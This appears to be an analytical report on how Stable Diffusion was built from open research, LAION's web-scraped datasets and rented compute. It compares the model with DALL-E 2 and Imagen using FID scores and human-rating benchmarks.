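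On ImageNet, the best latent diffusion model took the equivalent of 271 V100-days to train, while ADM, a pixel-based model from OpenAI, took 916. (The latent model was trained on A100s, with each A100-day counted as 2.2 V100-days.) The latent model also reached a slightly better FID without guidance and generated pictures about six times as fast. However, OpenAI also had a variant of ADM that made a small picture and then enlarged it with another diffusion model. This variant took only about 350 V100-days in total to train, and its FID with guidance was 3.85, against 3.60 for the latent model. Compression therefore saved more computing power in training than the best alternative, but only by a modest margin.

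### How much to compress

The choice of f matters a lot. Rombach and colleagues tested six values on ImageNet, using models with about the same number of weights and training each for 2 million steps on a single A100.

| f | Grid for a 256 × 256 picture | Pictures per training step | FID of photographs after compression and decompression | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pixels) | 256 × 256 | 7 | No autoencoder | Slow progress |
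| 2 | 128 × 128 | 9 | 0.16 | Slow progress |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 40 | 0.58 | Good |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 1.14 | Good |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 112 | 5.15 | Good |
| 32 | 8 × 8 | 112 | 31.83 | Stagnates early |

After 2 million steps, the FID of the f = 8 model was 38 points better than that of the pixel-based model. This is a huge gap, but comparing the models at equal step counts favors the latent one. The pixel-based model needed so much memory that only 7 pictures fitted into each training step, against 64 for f = 8, so it had processed 14 million pictures by the end and the f = 8 model 128 million. ADM shows that a pixel-based model can become very good with enough computing power, but for a group with a few chips, a comparison on one chip is the relevant one. Rombach and colleagues also compared the models after 35 V100-days of training each and report a similar result.

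At f = 32 the autoencoder limits image quality. The fourth column of the table gives the FID for real photographs passed through the encoder and decoder without any diffusion. At f = 8 they come back almost unchanged, with an FID of 1.14. At f = 32 the FID is 31.83, and no diffusion model can restore detail that the encoder has discarded, so the f = 32 model improved quickly at first and then stopped. Rombach and colleagues recommend f = 4 or f = 8, and Stable Diffusion uses 8.

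Most of this evidence rests on FID, but one study used human raters. They compared small photographs enlarged by a latent model and by a pixel-based model given the same amount of computing, and preferred the latent model's results 70.6% of the time.

### From the spring 2022 model to Stable Diffusion

In April 2022, the same month DALL-E 2 appeared, Rombach and colleagues revised their paper and added a larger text-to-image model with 1.45 billion weights. Four months later, they and their partners released Stable Diffusion. It uses the same method, with several changes listed in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which covers versions 1.1 to 1.4.

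| | Latent diffusion model, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion v1, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 32-layer transformer that trained together with the U-Net | CLIP's text encoder, with frozen weights |
| Training pictures | LAION-400M | LAION-2B (English captions) and selections from it |
| Resolution | 256 × 256 pixels | 256 × 256 at first, then 512 × 512 |
| Latent | 32 × 32 × 4 | 64 × 64 × 4 |
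| Weights | 1.45 billion | 860 million (U-Net) and 123 million (text encoder) |

Stable Diffusion was smaller than the April 2022 model, probably only because of the text encoder. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so the older model's encoder, with 32 layers of width 1,280, had roughly 630 million. That leaves about 820 million weights for its U-Net, close to the 860 million in Stable Diffusion's. The two U-Nets also have the same proportions. Podell and colleagues list the widths of successive levels in Stable Diffusion's U-Net as 1, 2, 4 and 4 times the base width, as in the April 2022 model.

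Stable Diffusion used OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with its weights frozen, so the developers did not have to train their own. CompVis credits the idea of a frozen encoder to the Imagen paper, which appeared in May 2022, three months before Stable Diffusion's release. For Imagen, Google chose T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion weights, over CLIP. Saharia and colleagues found that the two encoders did equally well on MS-COCO, but that raters preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL on harder prompts. Stable Diffusion's encoder is 37 times smaller than T5-XXL, which helps the model fit on a home computer but probably makes it worse at complicated prompts.

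Version 1.4 was trained for 237,000 steps on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, then for 934,000 steps on pictures of 512 × 512. In the last 225,000 steps, the developers deleted 10% of the captions to improve guidance. According to CompVis, versions 1.3 and 1.4 both continue from 1.2, with slightly different selections of attractive pictures, although Stability AI's description of "a few extra training steps" suggests that 1.4 continues from 1.3.

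Latent diffusion reduced the computing needed for each training picture, but Stable Diffusion was trained on far more pictures than the models that Rombach and colleagues had called expensive. CompVis reports that training took 150,000 A100-hours. Counting each A100-hour as 2.2 V100-hours, that is about 15 times as much computing as ADM needed. Stable Diffusion was therefore cheap to train only compared with what a pixel-based model would have cost for the same job.

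The model runs on modest hardware. CompVis asked users of its code to have a graphics card with at least 10 gigabytes of memory, and advised those with less to store each number in two bytes instead of four. At two bytes each, the U-Net and text encoder take up about 2 gigabytes.

### How the other models work

DALL-E mini generates a picture one token after another, as a language model generates a sentence, instead of using diffusion. It relies on an autoencoder called VQGAN, which Esser, Rombach and Ommer had introduced in 2020. With f = 16, VQGAN turns a picture of 256 × 256 pixels into 256 tokens, each an entry in a codebook of up to 16,384. A small transformer predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, and the decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Rombach and colleagues point out that transformers need much more computation for long sequences, so developers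 of such models have to compress pictures heavily and lose detail. With f = 8 the same picture has 1,024 tokens, and since attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, that part of the computation grows 16-fold. Keeping the sequence short and the transformer small made DALL-E mini cheap enough for a free website, but it also made the pictures crude.

DALL-E 2 works in two stages. First, a network with a billion weights, called the prior, turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, a vector that summarises what a fitting picture would contain. It makes two candidates and keeps the one that fits the text better. Then the decoder, a diffusion model with 3.5 billion weights, turns the embedding into a picture of only 64 × 64 pixels, and two smaller diffusion models enlarge it to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024. Using the embedding preserves variety under guidance. For the prompt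 "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table", GLIDE's pictures grew more alike as OpenAI raised the guidance weight, while DALL-E 2's stayed varied because the embedding had already fixed the content. But the embedding does not record well which property belongs to which object, so DALL-E 2 did worse than GLIDE on "a red cube on top of a blue cube". CompVis lists a similar failure for Stable Diffusion, with a red cube and a blue sphere. To train the enlarging models, OpenAI borrowed two techniques from Rombach and colleagues in Munich. It used small crops of pictures, and it deliberately damaged the input pictures so that the models learned to cope with flaws.

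In Imagen, T5-XXL encodes the prompt, and a diffusion model with 2 billion weights turns the encoding into a picture of 64 × 64 pixels without using an image embedding. Two more diffusion models, with 600 million and 400 million weights, enlarge the picture in the same two steps as in DALL-E 2. The text encoder is larger than the three diffusion models together. Saharia and colleagues justified its size with experiments in which a larger text encoder improved the pictures much more than a larger U-Net did. The encoder also adds less computation to training than its size suggests, because its weights stay frozen and Google could compute the text vectors for all captions in advance. The enlarging models learned from pictures with added noise and received the noise level as an input, which made them better at repairing flaws in the small picture.

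DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all do most of their work on a 64 × 64 grid. DALL-E 2 and Imagen draw a small picture at that size, while Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of a large one. The main difference in computation comes afterwards, because DALL-E 2 and Imagen need two more diffusion models to reach full size and Stable Diffusion needs one pass through a decoder. Stable Diffusion's final picture is also smaller, at 512 × 512 pixels against 1,024 × 1,024. DALL-E 2's four networks have 5.5 billion weights, which take up 11 gigabytes at two bytes each. Imagen's networks, including T5-XXL, have 7.6 billion and take up about 15. An enthusiast with a good graphics card could still have run DALL-E 2 by loading its networks one at a time, because the largest takes up only 7 gigabytes. It would have been slow, since DALL-E 2's decoder alone used 250 steps, compared with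 the 50 CompVis used to test Stable Diffusion. Efficiency explains why Stable Diffusion spread so easily, but DALL-E 2 stayed off home computers mainly because OpenAI did not release the weights.

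## Where did the open groups get their data, compute and methods?

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights and training pictures to itself, so anyone who wanted a similar model needed their own captioned pictures, chips and a working method. Stable Diffusion's developers got the pictures from a group of volunteers, the chips from Stability AI and the method from their own earlier research. At nearly every stage they also relied on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, whose weights OpenAI had published in January 2021.

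### Pictures from the public web

For most of 2021 outsiders had no captioned dataset as large as those the big companies used. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, and Google had trained two similar models, ALIGN and BASIC, on 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion. Neither company released its pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lists the datasets that were public. MS-COCO had 330,000 pairs and Conceptual 12M had 12 million. YFCC100M, collected from the photo site Flickr, had 100 million, but the text often had little to do with the picture, and OpenAI's researchers judged only 15 million pairs usable.

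LAION, a volunteer research community, built a dataset of captioned pictures that anyone could download. Its members searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with alt-text, the short description that a web page can attach to a picture for screen readers and search engines. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how they cleaned the data. They dropped pictures smaller than 5 kilobytes, captions shorter than five characters, and duplicates. Then they ran CLIP on each remaining pair and removed it if the cosine similarity between picture and caption was below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. This left 413 million pairs, about as many as OpenAI had used to train CLIP.

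LAION published the captions and the web addresses of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. It also wrote a free program that could download 100 million pictures in 20 hours on one ordinary computer. To test the data, the volunteers used a single gaming graphics card to train an open-source imitation of the first DALL-E on 7.2 million of the picture-caption pairs. For each caption, they had CLIP pick the best 8 of 128 generated pictures. They concluded that they had "closed the gap" to the private datasets. That was fair for the number of pairs, but the test was far too small to show that the pairs were as good as OpenAI's.

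On 31 March 2022, six days before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset 14 times larger than its previous one (Beaumont, 2022). It has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English captions. The volunteers used the same method as before, but with a slightly looser CLIP similarity threshold of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages. Filtering with CLIP removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates. The remaining captions are often crude. For the query "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset", the best match in the dataset has the caption "sun snow dog".

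Collecting the pairs took little computing power but several months. The volunteers rented about 300 small cloud computers, each of which worked through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links take four to six months, so the work must have begun in 2021. Beaumont says CLIP processes 1,800 pictures per second on one graphics chip, so the filtering needed roughly 7,700 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what training Stable Diffusion took.

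### The part of LAION-5B that Stable Diffusion used

CompVis reports that Stable Diffusion trained for 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B, then for 194,000 steps on LAION-High-Resolution, a selection of 170 million large pictures. The remaining 740,000 steps of version 1.4 used pictures that a program had rated as attractive. Hugging Face's *stable diffusion* page lists the selection for the last 225,000 steps as "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", where "5+" means a predicted rating of at least 5 out of 10. The program was a simple model on top of CLIP, and according to Stability AI it drew on ratings from Stable Diffusion's early testers.

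According to PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v-1-4-original*, each training step used 2,048 pictures. If that held throughout, the first stage covered 485 million pictures, only a fifth of the English pairs and not many more than LAION-400M had. LAION-5B offered a wider choice of large pictures, which a model needs to learn to draw at 512 × 512 pixels. Only 9.6 million pictures in LAION-400M measured at least 1,024 pixels on both sides, against the 170 million in LAION-High-Resolution.

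LAION's classifiers marked about 3% of the image-text pairs as unsafe and 6% of the English ones as watermarked. LAION kept these pairs in the dataset but labelled them so that users could decide whether to include them. It strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. Stable Diffusion, which was trained on part of the dataset, was released five months later under a licence that allowed commercial use.

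Google also used LAION's data, drawing nearly half of Imagen's training pairs from LAION-400M. So the open groups' data was at most slightly worse than Google's, but they were more willing to release a model trained on it.

### What the training cost

Mostaque put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000. That agrees with the 150,000 A100-hours on the model card if an hour on one chip costs $4:

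$$150{,}000 \text{ chip-hours} \times \$4 \text{ per chip-hour} = \$600{,}000$$

That looks like a rental price. The copy of the model card on Stability AI's *stable-diffusion* page lists Amazon's cloud service as the provider, so Stability AI probably rented the machines it called "our" cluster.

PromptLayer lists 32 machines with eight A100s each, or 256 chips. On those chips, the 150,000 chip-hours listed on the model card would take 586 hours, a little over 24 days. This fits Stability AI's August statement that training had taken place "over the last month". The same announcement mentions a cluster of 4,000 A100s, which makes the project sound much larger than it was. Running all 4,000 chips for a month would have used about 2.9 million chip-hours, almost 20 times the model card's figure.

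The $600,000 covers only the chips. It leaves out salaries, the earlier research in Munich and the work on the dataset, and it may leave out failed runs. Ben Cottier estimated that experiments and trial and error brought the computing bill for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to about four times the cost of the final run. The same ratio would put Stable Diffusion at $2.4 million. That is a guess, but a start-up with one generous investor could afford even that much. A university group could hardly have paid it from its normal budget, so Stability AI was hard to replace.

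Katherine Crowson, Stella Biderman and colleagues needed much less data and compute because they had found a way to generate pictures from text without training a model.

### An open method from 2021

*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a technique, public since April 2021, that combines CLIP with VQGAN, the autoencoder that DALL-E mini also used. The program starts with a random latent, turns it into a picture with VQGAN's decoder, and uses CLIP to measure how far the picture is from the prompt. Because both networks are differentiable, the program can calculate which small change to the latent would bring the picture closer, make that change, and repeat. Crowson and colleagues used 400 rounds per picture. CLIP's score for a single image is noisy, so in each round they averaged the scores of many randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies.

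The VQGAN-CLIP researchers asked OpenAI for access to the first DALL-E and the full GLIDE, but OpenAI refused. They instead compared their method with minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, and with the small version of GLIDE that OpenAI had released. Human raters scored how well each picture fitted its prompt from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, the better of two GLIDE settings 3.3, and minDALL-E 2.7, even though the other models were judged on the best of five attempts and VQGAN-CLIP on only one.

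This is weak evidence about quality in general. The researchers used only twelve prompts, which they chose themselves, and told raters to put fit to the prompt above beauty. Several prompts were for paintings or drawings, which suited a method not designed to produce photographs. The result does show that a year before DALL-E 2, people outside the large companies could already turn an arbitrary sentence into a recognisable picture by combining two networks that others had released publicly.

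### The people, and who got the credit

The people in the open groups of 2022 largely knew one another, though they worked for different employers. Crowson later became the lead generative AI developer at Stability AI. She and Ludwig Schmidt of the University of Washington both helped create LAION-5B. Biderman was lead researcher at EleutherAI, a collective that develops open language models, and Aran Komatsuzaki worked on LAION-400M while a member of EleutherAI. Rombach and Esser had built VQGAN in Ommer's group before Esser joined Runway, a company that makes video and image software.

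The open groups depended on sponsors for hardware. Beaumont thanks Hugging Face, Stability AI and a firm called doodlebot for the computing power used for LAION-5B. LAION's partners trained their own copies of CLIP on a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, with time funded by the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing.

Stability AI's launch announcement opens with "Stability AI and our collaborators", but it says that Esser and Rombach led the project, building on their earlier research, with support from EleutherAI, LAION and Stability AI's team. By this account, the central research came from a university and another company, while Stability AI provided the chips, the testers and some of the staff, and ran the launch. The model still became known as Stability AI's. ETCentric's August headline, for instance, credited the release to Stability AI alone.

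### What OpenAI and Google had given away

OpenAI published papers on all its image models and released weights for some. Google contributed to Stable Diffusion mostly through its papers.

| Work | What outsiders got | What Stable Diffusion took from it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) | Paper, code and weights, without the training pairs | The text encoder, and the filter that selected its training pictures |
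| ADM, or "guided diffusion" (OpenAI, 2021) | Paper, code and weights | Network design; the developers trained their own weights |
| GLIDE (OpenAI, December 2021) | Paper, and weights of a small version trained on filtered pictures | No weights |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) | Paper and sample pictures | "Insights", in Stability AI's word |
| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | Paper and sample pictures | The idea of a frozen text encoder |

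OpenAI released a small version of GLIDE with about 783 million weights, compared with 5 billion for the full model, and had removed pictures of people from its training data. Because the weights and LAION's dataset were both open, Clay Mullis, a LAION volunteer, was able to undo the effect of this filtering. He trained the small model further on part of LAION's English image-text pairs, and according to Beaumont, it could then draw humans again.

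CLIP mattered most. If OpenAI had kept it private, LAION would have had no good way of telling useful captions from useless ones, and Stable Diffusion's developers would have had to train a text encoder. LAION's partners later trained models on LAION-400M that "match or come close to" the originals, but OpenAI's CLIP had selected those 400 million pairs, so the reproduction still depended on it. Someone else might have published a similar model within a year or so, since Google had shown with ALIGN that the method worked elsewhere, but the open groups would still have lost a good part of the time they had.

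### Copying, or working in parallel?

The December 2021 version of the latent diffusion paper, which predates DALL-E 2, describes a text-to-image model with 645 million weights. Rombach and colleagues trained it first on LAION's pictures and then on Conceptual Captions, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Its FID on Conceptual Captions (lower is better) was 17.01, against 28.86 and 22.61 for two models that generated pictures token by token and had two to four times as many weights. The researchers called these results preliminary and expected to improve them with a larger text encoder, better pairs of text and picture, and an encoder that takes the current denoising step into account.

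The April 2022 version of the paper added the model with 1.45 billion weights. It came out at most a little over three weeks after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 that month. Stable Diffusion took 24 days to train even with 256 A100s. A university group would have needed longer for a model of similar size, so the group almost certainly began training before the announcement.

Stable Diffusion carried out only one of the three plans from December, using LAION's selections to get better training pairs. Instead of a larger text encoder, it used CLIP's, which was smaller than the April model's but probably represented captions better. The developers also dropped the third plan, because a frozen encoder processes the prompt once and does not take the denoising step into account. Stable Diffusion has neither the prior nor the enlarging models that distinguish DALL-E 2.

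Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Cottier, distinguishes several ways a rival can obtain a model or something like it. "Diffusion" here means the spread of a technology among developers. In open publication, the original developer makes the model available. Replication means training a model with an identical architecture from scratch and getting within 2% of the original's benchmark results. Incremental research means making a fairly small change to an existing method and producing something comparable or better.

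Stable Diffusion was incremental research that modified the Munich group's own method. It did not replicate DALL-E 2, which has a different architecture. LAION's copies of CLIP come much closer to being replications. Stable Diffusion's developers got the parts through open publication, and everyone else got the finished model the same way in August. Cottier calls this kind of chain a diffusion cascade, in which the components of a closed model spread first, making it easier to build something equivalent.

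He has another category, multiple discovery, for cases in which two groups reach the same result independently, often from shared earlier work. He found little of it among the models that followed GPT-3, but text-to-image models offer a good candidate. OpenAI's GLIDE paper and the first latent diffusion paper both appeared in December 2021 and described diffusion models that follow written prompts. Neither group could have copied the other's paper in time, and both had learned from ADM.

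DALL-E 2 may still have sped things up. Among the factors that accelerated GPT-3's successors, Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first, ahead of sponsored computing power and free software tools. Stability AI sponsored LAION before DALL-E 2 became public, but helping to collect a dataset is a much smaller commitment than paying for 150,000 chip-hours. The training run described in its announcement took place in July and early August, three months after DALL-E 2 and about a month after DALL-E mini's pictures had spread across the internet. By then any investor could see that millions of people wanted to make such pictures. DALL-E 2 plausibly influenced Stability AI's decision to pay for the run, but this is unproven because the company gave no date for the decision.

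Judging by the dates, OpenAI's announcement probably affected the timing and funding of the last and most expensive step far more than it affected the design.

 

The months between the releases of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are therefore the gap between projects that were running at the same time. A group that started from nothing in April 2022 would have needed longer, since at LAION's pace it would have spent four to six months just going through the links.

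## Did the open models match DALL-E 2 and Imagen in quality?

Stable Diffusion came close to DALL-E 2 but did not fully match it. People liked its images about as much, but DALL-E 2 followed prompts more accurately. Some versions of Stable Diffusion that outsiders trained further matched DALL-E 2 in visual quality. Imagen is harder to compare because Google let nobody outside the company test it.

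### FID scores

Google and OpenAI published zero-shot FID scores on MS-COCO for their closed models (lower is better). Saharia and colleagues reported 7.27 for Imagen, against 10.39 for DALL-E 2. A month later, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported 7.23 for Parti, Google's other unreleased model. *eDiff-I* (Balaji, Nah and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Nvidia, listed Stable Diffusion at 8.59 in a comparison of Nvidia's own model with its rivals.

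| Model | Announced or released | Zero-shot MS-COCO FID | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | December 2021 | 12.24 | Small version only |
| Latent diffusion, with guidance | April 2022 | 12.63 | Yes |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 10.39 | No |
| Imagen | May 2022 | 7.27 | No |
| Parti | June 2022 | 7.23 | No |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | 8.59 (uncertain) | Yes |

If the last figure, 8.59, is right, Stable Diffusion had a better FID than DALL-E 2 and was about 1.3 points behind Imagen. But the figure is hard to trace, because Balaji and colleagues give neither the version nor the guidance weight next to it. They also list the model with 1.4 billion weights, including the text encoder, although Stable Diffusion has just under 1 billion. The latent diffusion model of April 2022 has 1.45 billion, but Rombach and colleagues, who built it, reported an FID of 12.63 for it. The entry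 may therefore mix up the two models.

Some surveys contain the opposite mistake, listing the earlier model's score of 12.63 as Stable Diffusion's. With that score, Stable Diffusion would be worse than both DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, while with 8.59 it would be better than both.

Small differences in such tables mean little. Balaji and colleagues give the FID of their best model as 6.95 in a table and 7.04 in the text, a bigger gap than the 0.04 between Imagen and Parti.

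Even if Stable Diffusion's score of 8.59 is correct, it could show only that the model's pictures of everyday scenes, taken together, resembled the MS-COCO photographs at least as closely as DALL-E 2's did. Google computed Imagen's score with a guidance weight of 1.35 for the first of its three diffusion models, whereas people commonly run Stable Diffusion at about 7.5. The standard test also uses pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, so DALL-E 2 and Imagen get no credit for producing larger ones. Judging anything else, such as whether a picture fits its prompt, requires human raters.

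### Following the prompt

*Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (Petsiuk, Siemenn et al., November 2022) compared Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2 on counting, shapes and faces. Each task had ten easy, ten medium and ten hard prompts, and twenty graduate students in AI rated the pictures from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,600 ratings. The counting prompts ranged from "two cars" to "twelve boats arranged in three rows", and the shape prompts from a plain circle or star to a square water bottle next to a semicircular orange. The face prompts asked for realistic faces with particular features, and the hard ones for groups of people at awkward angles.

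The table gives each model's average rating as a percentage, then DALL-E 2's lead in points at each level of difficulty. A minus sign means Stable Diffusion was ahead.

| Task | Stable Diffusion, average | DALL-E 2, average | Lead on easy prompts | Lead on medium prompts | Lead on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.4 | 65.7 | 17.0 | −0.8 | 17.9 |
| Faces | 70.2 | 81.7 | 21.0 | 0.3 | 13.0 |
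| Shapes | 57.6 | 56.8 | −3.7 | −10.8 | 12.2 |

DALL-E 2 scored about 11 points higher than Stable Diffusion on counting and faces, and the two nearly tied on shapes. In the per-prompt scores that Petsiuk and colleagues published, DALL-E 2 rated higher on 59 of the 90 prompts and Stable Diffusion on 28, with three ties. The gap varied widely from prompt to prompt. Stable Diffusion won one easy counting prompt by 97 to 50 and lost another by 43 to 98. With so much variation, a difference between two averages over 30 prompts could easily be off by 8 or 9 points in either direction. DALL-E 2's leads on counting and faces are therefore probably real, but either model could be moderately better at shapes.

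On one of the medium face prompts, Stable Diffusion scored 91% and DALL-E 2 scored 20%, apparently the lowest possible score, which means every rater gave the picture 1 out of 5. DALL-E 2 had probably drawn nothing, since Petsiuk and colleagues note that content filters blocked some of the face pictures. Without this prompt, DALL-E 2 would have led the medium face prompts by 80 to 72 instead of tying. Leaving it out makes sense when judging how well DALL-E 2 can draw, but a refusal would have mattered to someone who had paid for credits.

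The study is small, and its raters were graduate students in AI, who know what image models tend to get wrong and may judge a miscounted group of boats more harshly than most people would. The students rated only three of the benchmark's 32 tasks, and none of the three was about artistic style, which mattered to many of Stable Diffusion's users. Petsiuk and colleagues do not name the version of Stable Diffusion they tested, referring only to Stability AI's DreamStudio website. They concluded that DALL-E 2 had a "slight advantage".

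HEIM, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, is much broader, with 26 models and 62 sets of prompts. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged at least 100 pictures for each quality measured. The table gives each model's win rate, the chance that it beats another model drawn at random. "Reasoning" here means getting objects, numbers and positions right.

| Model | Weights public | Match with prompt | Photorealism | Reasoning | Aesthetics |
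|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | No | 0.971 | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.843 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Yes | 0.691 | 0.88 | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Yes | 0.851 | 0.96 | 0.527 | 0.843 |
| Openjourney | Yes | 0.617 | 0.08 | 0.327 | 0.837 |
| DeepFloyd IF XL | Yes | 0.589 | 0.56 | 0.780 | 0.180 |
| DALL-E mini | Yes | 0.440 | 0.28 | 0.487 | 0.787 |

DALL-E 2 ranked first of 26 models at matching the prompt, followed by Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. DALL-E mini was far behind. The crowdworkers, who had no special knowledge of AI, agreed with the students, so it is fairly safe to say that DALL-E 2 followed prompts better.

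The size of DALL-E 2's lead is less clear, because a win rate doesn't measure how much higher a model scores than the others. Its win rate would be close to 1 even if every other model scored just below it. Win rates also depend on which models are compared, and 17 of the 26 are Stable Diffusion or models built on it. A model that narrowly beats Stable Diffusion will tend to beat many of those models too.

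Lee and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's API between December 2022 and June 2023. They do not name a version, and OpenAI could have changed the model without announcing it. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a fixed file, so the benchmark compares the model people downloaded in August 2022 with the DALL-E 2 that OpenAI was serving at least eight months after announcing it. If OpenAI improved DALL-E 2 after August 2022, the gap that month was smaller than these figures suggest.

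DALL-E 2 had a near-perfect win rate on reasoning, but its pictures were right only 47.2% of the time. That was the best result when Lee and colleagues ran an object detector over pictures for prompts such as "a photo of 3 suitcases" and "A potted plant is below a bird". Balaji and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. When they asked for a dog in a blue shirt and a cat in a red one, DALL-E 2 put both animals in red shirts and Stable Diffusion drew no cat. Neither model could write "NVIDIA rocks" on a puppy's shirt. Balaji and colleagues were promoting a competing model and chose the examples, though they say they picked the best of several attempts from each model.

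Outside developers made Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 by training Stable Diffusion v1.5 further on photographs. It matched prompts much better than v1.4 in general, but it was worse at reasoning tasks such as counting and relating the parts of a prompt to each other. On prompts that require knowledge of the world, such as the names of historical figures, it narrowly beat DALL-E 2, with a win rate of 0.96 against 0.947.

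### Looking like a photograph

HEIM's raters also judged, on a five-point scale, whether each picture was AI-generated or real. DALL-E 2 beat all 25 other models. Stable Diffusion v1.4 beat 22 models, losing only to DALL-E 2, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and a variant of Stable Diffusion with a weak safety mechanism. No model, open or closed, scored above 3 out of 5, while real photographs averaged 4.48.

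If Stable Diffusion's reported FID of 8.59 is correct, it beat DALL-E 2 on FID but lost to it in the raters' judgment. Both results can be true, since FID compares whole collections of pictures and the raters looked at one picture at a time. For example, if DALL-E 2 drew convincing photographs but arranged its scenes differently from the amateur snapshots in MS-COCO, its FID would be worse without its ratings being affected.

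Raters put DALL-E 2 slightly ahead, and their judgment is the better guide for someone who needs one believable photograph. FID is more relevant to someone who wants thousands of varied pictures, for instance to train another model. The disputed score is the only evidence that Stable Diffusion was better for that purpose, so this is a guess at most.

### Which pictures people liked

On aesthetics, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 had the same win rate as DALL-E 2, 0.843, and Openjourney was just behind at 0.837. Stable Diffusion v1.4 reached only 0.667 by itself, but 0.883, the highest of all, with Promptist, a small language model that rewrites the user's prompt. Users could therefore make up some of DALL-E 2's advantage in aesthetics by writing better prompts, without changing Stable Diffusion's weights.

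Some of the aesthetics scores are strange. DALL-E mini, whose crude pictures people had shared as jokes, scored higher than Stable Diffusion v1.4. Version 1.5 had a win rate of 0.197, far below version 1.4's, although both came from version 1.2 and differ only in that 1.5 was trained longer on the same selection of attractive pictures. Two such similar models are unlikely to differ so much in quality, so at least some of the gap must be noise. Lee and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from the aesthetics ratings because tastes vary and artists might judge differently from crowdworkers.

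Their results for pictures in particular art styles are also somewhat inconsistent. Their summary table gives DALL-E 2 a win rate of 0.32 against 0.78 for Stable Diffusion v1.4, but their text ranks DALL-E 2 third for beauty across these styles, behind Openjourney and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. The table probably combines several measures.

In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) tried to make such judgments more stable by training a model to predict them. They hired 57 annotators, who made 798,090 choices between two pictures for the same prompt. The pictures came from nine image models and a set of real photographs. Wu and colleagues then trained an open copy of CLIP to give the preferred picture in each pair a higher score, calculated as CLIP's usual similarity between prompt and picture, times 100.

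On pairs held back for testing, the predictor matched people's choices 83.3% of the time. A single annotator agreed with the average ranking 85.0% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. The model therefore predicts average taste about as well as a typical annotator, but its scores are still estimates of what people would prefer.

Wu and colleagues gave each image model 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four styles.

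| Model | Animation | Concept art | Painting | Photo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 27.34 | 26.54 | 26.68 | 27.24 | 26.95 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 27.26 | 26.61 | 26.66 | 27.27 | 26.95 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | 27.48 | 26.89 | 26.86 | 27.46 | 27.17 |
| Openjourney | 27.85 | 27.18 | 27.25 | 27.53 | 27.45 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 28.24 | 27.60 | 27.59 | 27.99 | 27.86 |

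DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1.4 have the same average score to two decimal places, and they differ by at most 0.08 in any style. Scores within each style varied by more than that between groups of 80 prompts, so the two models are tied. The differences further down the table are more meaningful than they look, because scores range only from 23.55, for the small public version of GLIDE, to 27.86. DALL-E mini and the latent diffusion model that preceded Stable Diffusion both score about 25.8.

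Annotators mostly agreed that DALL-E 2's pictures were better than the small GLIDE's, but they often disagreed about whether they were better than Stable Diffusion v1.4's. When two annotators compared the same pair of pictures, they agreed 91.5% of the time for DALL-E 2 against GLIDE and 66% of the time for DALL-E 2 against Stable Diffusion. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

The tie is consistent with DALL-E 2's lead in following prompts, because Wu and colleagues mainly measured how attractive the pictures were. They told annotators to rank an attractive picture above a distorted or blurry one even if the second fitted the prompt better, and to use fit mainly to decide between pictures of similar appeal. Their predictor also works on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so its scores cannot reflect the finer detail in DALL-E 2's larger ones.

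The choice of prompts could have favoured either model. For the three artistic styles, Wu and colleagues took prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and pictures, which may favour that model. They reduced this bias by having ChatGPT remove artists' names and other style words that those users had learned to add. They also dropped prompts that DALL-E 2's safety filter rejected, so refusals did not lower its score. They got the DALL-E 2 pictures through the API and collected their dataset between March and June 2023, so they too tested a later service, which was not necessarily the model of April 2022.

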